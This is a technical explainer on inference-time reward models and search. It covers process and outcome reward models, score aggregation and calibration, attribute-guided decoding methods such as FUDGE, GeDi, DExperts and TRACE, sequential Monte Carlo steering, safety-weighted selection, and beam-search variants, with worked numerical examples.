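An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained to give each finished answer a single score. A system can also pass it unfinished answers, but it hasn't learned to judge them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by cutting solutions after each step and scoring every piece with Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM. The ORM scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, higher than several older process reward models (PRMs) but about half the 78.3 of the PRM of the same size. On finished answers the two were almost equal, with the ORM reaching 68.9 percent on best-of-8 and the PRM 69.3 percent. How well an ORM ranks finished answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do in a staged search.

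A process reward model (PRM) can base its scores mostly on the final answer. In four of the open PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the last step received the lowest score in more than 40 percent of solutions. That step usually states the answer, so a PRM that gives low scores only to that step can't be used to prune bad solutions early.

A reward model can learn to score steps from outcome labels alone, but a right answer doesn't guarantee that every step was right. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the good or bad state of the reasoning after each step as a hidden variable. It adds up the probabilities of all sequences of states that could have led to the observed result. For a right answer, these include sequences in which the reasoning went wrong and later recovered.

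### The generator as its own scorer

The simplest score to obtain uses token probabilities that the generator has already computed. A system can add up the logarithms of the probabilities of a prefix's tokens and divide by the number of tokens, so that longer prefixes aren't penalised. For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, this gives −0.57. The score measures how typical the text is of the generator, so a common mistake can score highly. In the experiment with PaLM-540B described earlier, weighting votes by this kind of score was no better than counting them equally.

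The generator can also evaluate itself if the system asks it whether a step is right and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* tests this on questions about images. InternVL2.5-8B wrote 16 answers per question and then scored them without any training as a judge. Choosing the top-scoring answer improved accuracy by an average of 1.0 point over a single answer. After ordinary PRM training, the same model's scores raised the gain to 4.6 points. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge, also not trained for the role, accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with a single answer. These results suggest that most of a PRM's usefulness comes from its training, but they come from small models choosing among finished answers and may not hold for stronger generators.

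### Turning step scores into one number

A partial completion of five steps has five scores, and the search needs one number to rank it by. The simplest rules take the last score, the lowest score or the product of them all. They can disagree even on short answers:

| | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| Answer B | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.343 |

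A ranks above B by last score and by product, but below it by minimum. The product also depends on how finely the text is divided into steps. If A had one more middle step with a good score of 0.8, its product would drop to 0.324, below B's.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the right way to combine step scores depends on the labels. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, the product or the minimum makes sense, because the whole answer is sound only if every step is. If each score is a value, the last one already reflects everything before it. A prefix with values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 has a 50 percent chance of success, but multiplying them would give 12.5 percent. This was consistent with their experiments, where the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, and the product and minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or an LLM judge. Their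 comparison of label sources used the product throughout, which probably put the rollout-trained PRM at a disadvantage on best-of-8.

Other systems average the scores, as *FunPRM* does for computer programs. An average doesn't shrink just because there are more steps, but it can stay high despite a fatal step if several others are good.

Puri and colleagues added a fourth option, which they call model aggregation. They join all the steps into one block of text, without markers between them, and use the PRM to score the whole block once. This uses the PRM as if it were an ORM for partial answers. The score can't be calculated from the separate step scores, so the example above can't show which answer would score best under this method.

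They compared all four rules in their particle filter, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer. Scoring the whole prefix at once improved accuracy the most as the number of particles grew. But the test used only 100 problems from MATH-500. At 60 percent accuracy, the standard error is about 5 points, so small gaps between rules could be due to chance. The test also covered only one PRM, and Zhang and colleagues' findings suggest that a different rule could work best for a PRM trained on different labels.

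### How far scores overstate success

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested whether a PRM's score for a prefix matches the generator's actual success rate from that point, so that a score of 0.8 means it succeeds 80 percent of the time. They had six generators write solutions, cut each solution off after every step, and had the same generator finish each prefix many times. They then compared the share of right answers with the PRM's score.

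The expected calibration error summarises the gap between prefixes' scores and their actual success rates. It groups prefixes with similar scores, takes the difference between each group's average score and its success rate, and averages these differences, giving larger groups more weight. If all the prefixes scored 0.8 and half of them succeeded, the error would be 0.3. The table shows the error for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with three of the generators, before and after the correction described below.

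| Generator | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | AIME 2024–25, before | AIME 2024–25, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Nearly all of the error on the AIME problems was overestimation. For R1-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, scores and success rates differed by about 50 percentage points on average. Part of the reason is that the PRM's only input is the text, so it gives a prefix the same score whether a weak or a strong generator will finish it.

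To correct the PRM's overestimates, Park and colleagues replaced its output layer and trained the new one on rollouts for 500 problems. The new layer predicts quantiles of the success rate instead of one number. For the 10 percent quantile, the training loss penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equal underestimate, so the prediction is a conservative estimate. Standard corrections that only rescale the scores did worse, particularly on AIME, because the PRM greatly overestimates the success rate for some prefixes but is roughly accurate for others.

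Some of the improvement is less impressive than it looks. Llama-3.2-1B solves fewer than 1 percent of the AIME problems, so always predicting zero would also give an error close to zero. Park and colleagues note that this kind of measure can reward a constant prediction.

Calibration matters more when a method uses the size of the scores, not just their order. Best-of-N and beam search use only the order, so any correction that preserves it leaves their choices unchanged. Resampling in proportion to the scores also depends on their size. If two prefixes have true values of 0.3 and 0.1 but scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the better one gets 1.3 times as many copies on average, when it should get three times as many.

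It also matters when the system uses a score to decide how many answers to write. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for at least one success with probability C is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

For C = 0.99, the formula gives 7 attempts at p = 0.5 and 44 at p = 0.1, after rounding up. Park and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where best-of-64 reached 85.4 percent. The original scores were so high that the system generated about one answer per problem and reached 79.9 percent. With the corrected scores, it reached 83.7 percent using 23 percent of the full budget. But on AIME, it used more than 90 percent of the budget for every generator.

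More recent PRMs build the uncertainty into training. The model in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* learns from the number of successful rollouts, not just the ratio, and outputs a mean μ and a concentration κ. The standard deviation of its estimate is

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

With μ = 0.8, this is 0.18 at κ = 4 and 0.04 at κ = 99, so a search should sometimes trust one prefix's score much more than another's, even when the scores are equal. Marking down answers with many uncertain steps improved best-of-16 by 1.3 to 3.4 points over a standard PRM, depending on the base model. In October 2026, *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* reported lower calibration errors than this model on all four of its benchmarks, with a particularly large reduction in overestimates.

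Overestimation is still common. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) found that both conventional and generative PRMs often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. It attributes this partly to the training data, where "correct" labels far outnumber the others because even a failed solution usually has several correct steps before its first error.

### From mathematics to code

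Most PRMs learn from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. To see how well they transfer, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, trained one 72-billion-parameter PRM on mathematical solutions and another on programming solutions. Each then chose among finished programs. These are the results for eight programs per task from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

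| Selection | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 81.1 | 72.2 | 14.2 | 49.0 |
| Majority voting | 81.5 | 73.7 | 15.6 | 50.7 |
| PRM trained on mathematics | 86.0 | 77.3 | 22.6 | 54.2 |
| PRM trained on code | 84.2 | 78.6 | 18.7 | 52.3 |

Over three generators and four benchmarks, the mathematics PRM did better than the code PRM in eight of twelve cases, worse in two and equally well in two. This is good evidence that a mathematics PRM can be useful for code, but weaker evidence that training on code brings no advantage, because the two data sets also differed in quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues built the mathematics data set partly from human labels and filtered it by agreement between several models, while a language model labelled the code data set. The benefit also shrank with a stronger generator. For QwQ-32B-Preview on BigCodeBench,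 selecting with either PRM gave slightly worse programs than a single attempt.

Generative PRMs may transfer to new subjects better than conventional ones. ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics, but Khalifa and colleagues report that it beat a conventional PRM by 4.5 percent on part of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and by 8 percent on part of GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

All of these tests rank finished answers, which is easier than judging half a program that can't be run yet. The PRM for software tests mentioned above does judge unfinished text, scoring every extended reasoning path and keeping the best three for the next step. But its training data came from that task, so its results don't show how a mathematics PRM would do on the same task.

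## Attribute classifiers that score unfinished text

People often want a text to have properties unrelated to correctness, such as being formal, staying on a topic or containing no insults. For such a property, or attribute, the scorer in the staged loop is an attribute classifier, which estimates the probability that the finished text will have it. The classifier can also guide the choice of each token, and Bayes' theorem gives the exact rule for doing so.

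### From Bayes' theorem to a decoding rule

Let a stand for the attribute and x for a possible next token. The generator supplies P(x | prefix). Guided decoding needs P(x | prefix, a), which is the probability of x among only those texts that will end up with the attribute. By Bayes' theorem,

P(x | prefix, a) = P(x | prefix) × P(a | prefix + x) / P(a | prefix)

The denominator is the same for every token, so the system can multiply the generator's probability by the classifier's and rescale the products to sum to one. Here is the calculation for three tokens:

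| Token | Generator | Classifier | Product | Guided probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

C has the best classifier score, but B becomes the most probable token because the generator gives C a low probability. This is the same rule that produces the tilted distribution, with a reward of 1 for texts with the attribute and 0 for the rest. The classifier's probability is then the value of the prefix.

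The products add up to 0.42. By the rules of probability, this sum must equal P(a | prefix), the chance of the attribute before the next token is known. If the classifier gives 0.6 for the prefix alone, its predictions are inconsistent. The rescaling removes this mismatch, so it doesn't affect the choice of this token, but it matters when a system compares different prefixes. CD-Q, the second training method for controlled decoding, works by reducing this kind of mismatch. A classifier can be consistent without being accurate, as when it always outputs 0.5.

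### Predicting the finished text from its beginning

An ordinary classifier, like an outcome reward model, is trained to judge only complete texts. It also estimates whether the words so far look formal, for example, when guided decoding requires an estimate of whether the finished text will be formal.

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) changed the training data to fix this. It cut each labelled text after every token and gave all the resulting prefixes the label of the complete text. A formal sentence of 20 tokens becomes 20 training examples, all labelled "formal". Some of these labels look odd, because a two-word prefix could begin either a formal or an informal sentence, but as with process reward models, training moves the score towards the average label of similar prefixes.

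Such a classifier can steer the generator toward meeting a requirement several words ahead. In one of Yang and Klein's examples, the generator had to complete a couplet with a line of exactly ten syllables that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables it could have written "clear", which rhymes but would have come too early. It wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

The classifier's predictions depend on who or what wrote its training texts. For poetry and topics, Yang and Klein trained on 10 million texts from the generator, GPT-2 Medium, so the classifier learned how that model tends to continue a text. For formality, they used a separate collection of formal and informal sentences, so the classifier predicts how the writers of those sentences would have continued a text, which may differ from what the generator would do.

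To save time, FUDGE scores only the generator's 200 most probable tokens at each position. It can't choose a token outside this list, however well that token would suit the attribute. Yang and Klein cite this limit and classifier errors as reasons why the method can't guarantee that the output has the attribute.

### What FUDGE achieved

In the poetry test, the system had to complete the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets with a line that kept the metre, rhymed with the first line and ended a sentence. In the topic test, it wrote 420 short texts on seven topics, each defined by a list of words. The score was the number of different related words it used that were not on the list, so repeating listed words did not raise the score. One of the comparison methods, PPLM, uses gradients from a classifier to change the generator's internal activations as it writes.

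| Method | Couplets meeting all three rules (%) | Related words per text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium alone | 0 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium | 21 | 0.28 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.48 |
| FUDGE | 44 | 0.59 |

Shakespeare's own lines scored 45 percent, because the automatic checker rejects old pronunciations and loose rhymes. The poetry score therefore measures how closely lines follow a narrow rule. Human judges supported the topic result, marking 74 percent of FUDGE's texts as on topic, compared with 45 percent of PPLM's. They rated the two about equally fluent.

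The third test was translation from informal Spanish conversation into more formal English. Average formality, measured by a separate classifier, rose only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.51. BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations, rose from 17.0 to 18.0, so the translations became more formal without losing meaning.

### Classifiers made from language models

FUDGE runs its classifier once for each candidate token, which is why it needs a small classifier and a short list. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a way to score the whole vocabulary at once. They trained a small language model to write in two modes, one for text with the attribute and one for text without it. In each mode, a single pass gives the probability of every possible next token. Bayes' theorem then turns the two sets of probabilities into a classifier:

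P(a | text) = P(a) × P(text | a) / [P(a) × P(text | a) + P(not a) × P(text | not a)]

Suppose the two modes are equally likely so far, and a token has probability 0.04 in the desired mode and 0.01 in the other. After this token, the probability that the text has the desired attribute is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8.

The comparison also cancels whatever the two modes have in common. Krause and colleagues trained the modes on positive and negative film reviews, then used them to guide GPT-2 XL as it continued the openings of book chapters. Both modes make words such as "cinematic" more likely, so the comparison gives these words no advantage. Judges said that 61 percent of the texts resembled film reviews when the positive mode generated them directly, but only 2 percent did when the two modes guided GPT-2 XL, and the guided text was still more positive than usual. Guidance raised the time per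 token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds, compared with 3.1 seconds for PPLM.

The final method departs from Bayes' theorem by raising the classifier's probability to the power of 30. A classifier score of 0.9 then gives a token 34 times as much weight as a score of 0.8, compared with 1.1 times under the plain rule. Krause and colleagues chose this exponent partly by looking at the quality of the output.

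They also had trouble judging unfinished text. Their toxicity classifier couldn't assign a high probability to "non-toxic" until a text had ended, which is probably why some outputs stopped mid-sentence. Raising the prior odds of "non-toxic" by a factor of about 7 solved the problem.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, use two separate small models. They train an expert on text with the desired attribute and an anti-expert on text with the undesired one. At each position they add the difference between the two models' logits to the generator's logits, which is the same as computing

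generator's probability × (expert's probability / anti-expert's probability)^α

By Bayes' theorem, this ratio is the factor by which the token changes the odds of the attribute. With α = 1, DExperts therefore weights tokens by the odds, p / (1 − p), whereas FUDGE weights them by p. Classifier scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 correspond to odds of 0.25, 2.33 and 9, which would give the three tokens in the first table probabilities of 0.09, 0.40 and 0.51, making C the most likely. With α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues used against toxicity, C's probability would be 0.83. To keep the text fluent, they choose only among the tokens that make up the top 90 percent of the generator's probability.

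The test used 10,000 harmless prompts, with 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. Perspective API, an online classifier, scored the continuations for toxicity. Fluency is harder to measure, so the test used perplexity as a proxy, which is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability.

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
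| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0 | 25.5 |
| GeDi | 21.7 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1 | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8 | 32.4 |

The first column gives the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, which is higher than the chance that any single continuation is toxic. If every continuation carried the same risk, 52 percent in that column would mean about 3 percent per continuation. This may explain why human judges, who compared single continuations, saw a smaller difference. They found DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 percent more often than the reverse, and found the two equally fluent.

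An expert pair needs little data. Training for three minutes on about 650 toxic comments was enough to match GeDi. The pair also worked on the smallest GPT-3 model, whose weights Liu and colleagues couldn't access, and cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5 to 11.1 percent.

### Computing the expectation with a hidden Markov model

All these classifiers have to predict how the text will continue. In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) instead calculate P(a | prefix), which they call the expected attribute probability because it is an average over every possible ending. A real language model has far too many possible endings to add up, so they do the calculation for a simplified copy of the generator.

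The simplified copy is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between a fixed number of hidden states and emits one token at each step. Weng and colleagues train it once, on samples from the generator, and reuse it for every attribute. The classifier has to be simple too, so it gives each token in the vocabulary a weight w between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights of all the tokens in the text.

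With these two restrictions, the future depends only on the current hidden state. Before generation starts, the program works backwards from the last position and computes F(z), the expected product of all remaining weights, for each state z. During generation it only has to keep track of how probable each state is:

P(a | prefix) = (product of the weights so far) × Σ_z P(z | prefix) × F(z)

For example, suppose the weights so far multiply to 0.95. The model is in a calm state with probability 0.7, where the expected product of future weights is 0.9, and in an angry state with probability 0.3, where it is 0.4. The result is 0.95 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.71.

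This calculation is exact for the hidden Markov model but only approximate for the generator. The classifier is crude, since a product of weights ignores word order and can't distinguish "stupid, not brave" from "brave, not stupid". Weng and colleagues confirmed that it predicts toxicity less accurately than a neural classifier, but it still worked well for guiding generation. With Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 23 to 2 percent, while perplexity rose only from 15.8 to 17.7. With a hidden Markov model trained on a tenth of the data, the share was 3 percent.

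Guided generation took about 1.1 times as long as unguided generation, compared with two to three times for GeDi and DExperts. Adding an attribute required fitting only the token weights, which took about ten seconds. Fitting them to imitate one of 76 characters, such as Abraham Lincoln or Thor, took about three seconds.

It is harder to say whether TRACE removes more toxicity than the older methods. On GPT-2 Large, the TRACE paper lists 2.6 percent for TRACE and 12.8 percent for DExperts. Its figures for GeDi and DExperts are identical to those of Liu and colleagues, but it lists 25.4 percent for GPT-2 alone, where they measured 52.0. The rows were probably not scored under the same conditions, so part of TRACE's lead over DExperts may come from differences in scoring.

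### Weighting whole partial completions

A system can use the same classifier without touching the token probabilities. It lets the generator write freely up to the next pause and then gives each partial completion a weight. At every pause it multiplies the weight by

P(a | new prefix) / P(a | old prefix)

If the latest sentence raises the chance of a formal text from 0.4 to 0.6, the partial completion's weight grows by a factor of 1.5; if it lowers the chance to 0.2 instead, the weight halves. A particle filter then resamples the partial completions in proportion to their weights, copying some and dropping others.

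Weighting partial texts at intervals takes far fewer classifier scores than guiding every token. For eight texts of 100 tokens, scoring 200 candidates for each token takes 160,000 scores, while scoring the eight texts every 20 tokens takes 40. The system can therefore use a slower and better scorer, such as a program that runs unfinished code. However, it can only choose among texts the generator has already written.

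*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) proposed this approach for constraints that prompts alone don't reliably enforce. It requires a similar amount of computation to beam search. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) built on it by combining fast checks on single tokens with slow checks on partial texts.

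The fast check is usually a grammar, such as the rules of a programming language. At each position, the system blocks every token that would break those rules. Many systems do nothing more, but blocking tokens distorts the output. Suppose the generator starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5, and both are legal. The legal next tokens have a total probability of 0.02 after A and 0.98 after B. If the system only blocks illegal tokens, half of its texts start with A, compared with 2 percent of the legal texts that the generator would write without blocking.

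Loula and colleagues correct this by multiplying each text's weight by L, the total probability of the legal tokens at that position. Here L is 0.02 after A and 0.98 after B, which restores the right proportions. The slow check enters the same formula:

new weight = old weight × L × (slow score of new prefix / slow score of old prefix)

The experiments tested the method on four tasks, with ten partial completions at a time. The scores are accuracies, except on the molecule task, where the score measures how much a molecule resembles a drug.

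| Task | Slow check | Generator alone | Grammar only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals for a planning program | Simulate a known plan | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.419 |
| Molecules | Check whether the partial molecule is valid | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.577 |
| Data-science programs | Run the statements so far on a test case | 0.213 | not used | 0.407 |
| Database queries | Check that each column belongs to a queried table | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.620 |

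The generators were Llama models from 2024, with 70 billion parameters for the data-science task and 8 billion for the others. The slow checks accounted for much of the improvement. The correction for blocked tokens helped less, and resampling helped on every task except database queries.

The full method produces ten texts where the generator alone produces one, so the table overstates the benefit of checking early. A fairer baseline applies the same checks and corrections only to finished texts. On three of the four tasks, the full method did at least as well as this baseline with a tenth as many texts. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but they need material that many applications lack, such as a test case or a plan known to work.

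### Sentences with a given structure

*Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to the grammar of ordinary English, which has no simple rules for blocking tokens. The user supplies the structure of a sentence as a tree with the words left blank, and the system has to fill them in.

The scorer assigns each word two tags that together encode its place in the tree. One version uses the whole sentence and sets the final weight, while another uses only the words so far and guides selection. The first recovers the structure of test sentences with an F1 score of 95.4 out of 100, and the second reaches 68.8 when built on GPT-2 Large. The two use different language models, but some of the gap must come from the missing words, since a word's role in English often depends on what follows it.

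Errors in the early scores don't affect the weight of a finished sentence. When the ratios at successive pauses are multiplied, the early scores cancel and only the finished sentence's score remains. But a bad early score can still eliminate a good candidate before it is finished.

The results show how much depends on what the generator proposes:

| Method, with GPT-2 Large | Partial sentences at a time | F1 for the requested structure |
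|---|---|---|
| No control | 1 | 12.3 |
| Generator proposes, scorer selects | 20 | 28.3 |
| Generator and word model propose, scorer selects | 6 | about 93 |

The word model in the last row is a simple table of which words tend to fill which grammatical roles. Without it, GPT-2 almost never writes a sentence with the requested structure, so the scorer has almost no correct candidates to choose from. The word model also restricted the vocabulary, which made the sentences more repetitive, particularly with GPT-2. GPT-4 scored 53.3 with five examples in its prompt, and only 70.2 when the prompt contained a correct sentence to copy. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

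### Several attributes at once

A system can steer text toward several attributes at once by multiplying their classifiers' probabilities. FUDGE did this for the couplets, with separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence. For topics, requiring every word on the list would have been too strict, so Yang and Klein added the log probabilities for all N words and multiplied the sum by 4/N, which is roughly equivalent to asking for any four.

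Multiplying the classifiers' probabilities is only correct if the attributes are independent. Suppose half of all endings to a line satisfy both metre and rhyme and the other half satisfy neither. Each classifier gives 0.5, so the product is 0.25, but the true probability of getting both is 0.5. If half the endings satisfied only metre and the other half only rhyme, the product would still be 0.25, but the true probability would be zero.

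TRACE can avoid this error. Weng and colleagues multiply the token weights of the two classifiers to combine them into one, and the hidden Markov model averages the combined classifier over the possible endings. The combined classifier scores each ending on both attributes together, so the attributes need to be independent only once the whole text is known. When they used TRACE to write text that was both political and non-toxic, toxicity fell about as far as with the non-toxic classifier alone, and the text was about as political as with the political classifier alone.

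Attributes can also change within a text. In *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation*, Spangher, Hua and colleagues (2023) gave each sentence of a news article its own role, such as "main event" or "evaluation". Their classifier also predicts the roles of neighbouring sentences, and the system multiplies these predictions, giving less weight to more distant sentences. Overall, the articles were best when the classifier took the whole sequence of roles into account. Its predictions were much less accurate for sentences further from the current one, which supports giving them less weight.

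### Setting the weight on safety

When one of the goals is safety, someone has to decide how much it should count. A common score is

r − λc

where r is a reward for helpfulness, c is a cost for harm, and λ is usually set by hand. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate λ from a limit on the average cost. The user chooses the limit, and the method, LARA, finds the smallest λ that meets it.

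For example, suppose the generator writes two answers equally often. The harmful one has reward r = 2 and cost c = 3, and the other has r = 1 and c = −1. The system draws an answer with probability proportional to exp(r − λc). With λ = 0, it draws the harmful answer 73 percent of the time, and the average cost is 1.9. The average cost falls to zero when it draws the harmful answer 25 percent of the time, which happens at λ = 0.52.

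In practice, Chittepu and colleagues generate 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts, score them all for reward and cost, and reweight the same answers for different values of λ. The average cost can only fall or stay the same as λ grows, so a binary search finds the right value quickly. These are their results for best-of-20 with Llama-3.2-3B, where a lower cost is safer:

| Limit on average cost | λ | Measured average cost |
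|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | |

The answers met the loosest limit without any penalty. Near the strictest achievable limit, λ grows so large that helpfulness hardly counts. No weight can meet a stricter limit, because the generator doesn't write enough safe answers.

The limit applies only to the average, so a few very harmful answers can pass if the others are safe enough. It also depends on users' prompts resembling the 2,000 in the calibration set. The theory covers the selection of complete answers. For guidance at every token, Chittepu and colleagues call the same λ a heuristic, because exact guidance would again require averaging over all possible endings.

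Their experiments with token-level guidance show again why prefixes need their own scorer. One method applied a reward model for complete answers to unfinished ones, and another gave each prefix the preference label of its complete answer. Both did poorly on helpfulness. CD-Q, which learns to predict the expected future reward, was the strongest of the three, but separate reward models still rated all three as less helpful than the unguided generator. Best-of-N balanced helpfulness and safety better.

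### Fluency, bias and hollow compliance

Stronger guidance pushes the generator towards words it would rarely choose otherwise. In the couplet test, perplexity rose from 44 to 71 under FUDGE. Raising TRACE's guidance-strength multiplier from 1 to 1.8 steadily lowered toxicity and raised perplexity. Errors can also build up when a classifier intervenes at each of hundreds of tokens.

However, perplexity can miss serious damage to fluency. Yang and Klein tested a simple method that adds a fixed bonus to every word on the topic list, and it often mostly repeated those words. Because repetition is easy to predict, the method's perplexity was 33.8, better than the unguided generator's 37.1. But human judges rated its fluency at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for the unguided generator.

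A text can also score well on the classifier after losing its intended meaning. In the translation test, Yang and Klein passed the finished translation through a model trained to rewrite text in a formal style. The formality score rose to 0.96, nearly twice as high as FUDGE's, but BLEU dropped from 17.0 to 7.9 because the formal sentences no longer had the meaning of the Spanish.

Liu and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found toxicity classifiers to be far from accurate, partly because they rely on misleading surface features. A classifier may, for example, treat the name of a minority group or the spelling of a dialect as a sign of abuse. Guided decoding can greatly amplify a slight bias of this kind. Suppose two harmless words are equally likely, and the classifier gives the standard spelling a non-toxicity score of 0.95 and the dialect spelling 0.90. The generator then produces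 the standard spelling 1.06 times as often as the dialect one under the plain Bayes rule, and about five times as often with GeDi's power of 30. If the same kind of classifier is used to evaluate the output, the output will look less toxic, which is why Liu and colleagues also had people compare the texts.

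## Keeping the highest-scoring candidates: beam search and its variants

At every pause, step-level beam search continues the highest-scoring unfinished answers and drops the rest.

### The algorithm

A system with N candidates keeps the k = N/M with the highest scores and extends each survivor in M ways, which brings the number back to N. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, use this version:

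```
write N different first steps
repeat until the answers are finished, for at most 40 rounds:
    score all N partial completions
    keep the k = N/M with the highest scores
    sample M next steps for each survivor
return one answer by weighted voting
```

A larger M drops more candidates at each pause. With M = 1 nothing is dropped, and the method becomes best-of-N. With M = N only one candidate survives each pause, as in the block-by-block selection of controlled decoding. Snell and colleagues use "beam width" for M, while *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses it for k. With 64 candidates, a beam width of 4 leaves 16 survivors in the first paper and 4 in the second.

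In one round with N = 4, k = 2 and M = 2, four partial answers, A to D, have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The system keeps A and B and samples two next steps for each. If the scores are exact values and the generator finishes all four new candidates on its own, an average of 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4 of them will be right. Without the selection, the average would be 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 2.1.

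Now suppose the extensions of A score 0.95 and 0.85, and those of B score 0.80 and 0.40. The next round keeps both extensions of A, so every later candidate shares A's first step. If the scorer missed an error in that step, the search has no candidates left without it.

### Ranking by score and ranking by probability

The older, token-level beam search from machine translation ranks partial texts by probability and can compare every possible next token. There are too many possible paragraphs to compare them all, so step-level search samples M of them, some of which may be nearly identical.

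How candidates are ranked matters more than how long each step is, since probable text isn't always correct. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested beam search ranked by probability on eight open models, using AIME problems and GPQA science questions. Wider beams left accuracy flat or lowered it. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason at length, accuracy fell sharply once the beam held more than two candidates. These results are evidence against ranking by probability, but they provide little evidence about beam search with a reward model.

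A search can also combine the two rankings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the formula

rank = Σ log π(step) + λ × V(prefix)

where π is the generator's probability for each step and V is the scorer's estimate. The weight λ needs care because the two terms have very different sizes. Suppose one prefix has a log-probability of −30 and a value of 0.3, and another has −45 and 0.9. The second ranks higher only if λ is above 25. Log-probabilities also keep falling as a text grows, so a small λ favours short steps.

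### Separate subtrees

Diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) stops one strong candidate from taking over the whole search. Beeching, Tunstall and Rush introduced it in Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024) after noticing that the beam collapsed onto one line of reasoning when a single step received a high score.

DVTS divides the N candidates into N/M groups of M. It keeps the highest-scoring candidate in each group and samples M extensions of it, without comparing candidates across groups. In the second round of the example, beam search kept two extensions of A. If A and B had started in different groups, DVTS would have kept the best extension of each.

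The drawback is that DVTS can drop a good candidate because its group contains a better one, while keeping a weaker candidate from another group. If A and B start in the same group, DVTS keeps A and C, even though B scored much higher than C. With random grouping, this happens one time in three. Wang and colleagues use a more general form, in which each group can run a beam search that keeps several candidates.

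### Sharing out the extensions

Beam search gives every survivor the same number of extensions, however far apart their scores are. Reward-balanced search (REBASE), which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, introduced, sets the number from the scores:

W_j = round( B × exp(R_j / T) / Σ_i exp(R_i / T) )

W_j is the number of extensions for candidate j, R_j is its score, and B is the number of unfinished answers. The temperature T controls how much a high score counts. For the four candidates above, with B = 4 and T = 0.5, the values of W_j before rounding are 1.72, 1.41, 0.52 and 0.35, so candidate A gets two extensions, candidates B and C get one each, and candidate D gets none.

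This table compares the methods on the same four scores. The last column again assumes that the scores are exact and that the generator finishes alone.

| Method | A (0.9) | B (0.8) | C (0.3) | D (0.1) | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Beam search, k = 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| DVTS, A and B in different groups | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| DVTS, A and B in the same group | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.4 |
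| REBASE, T = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| REBASE, T = 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.9 |
| REBASE, T = 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |

When the scores are exact, the methods that concentrate on A and B do better. Keeping C helps only if the scorer has underrated C or overrated the others.

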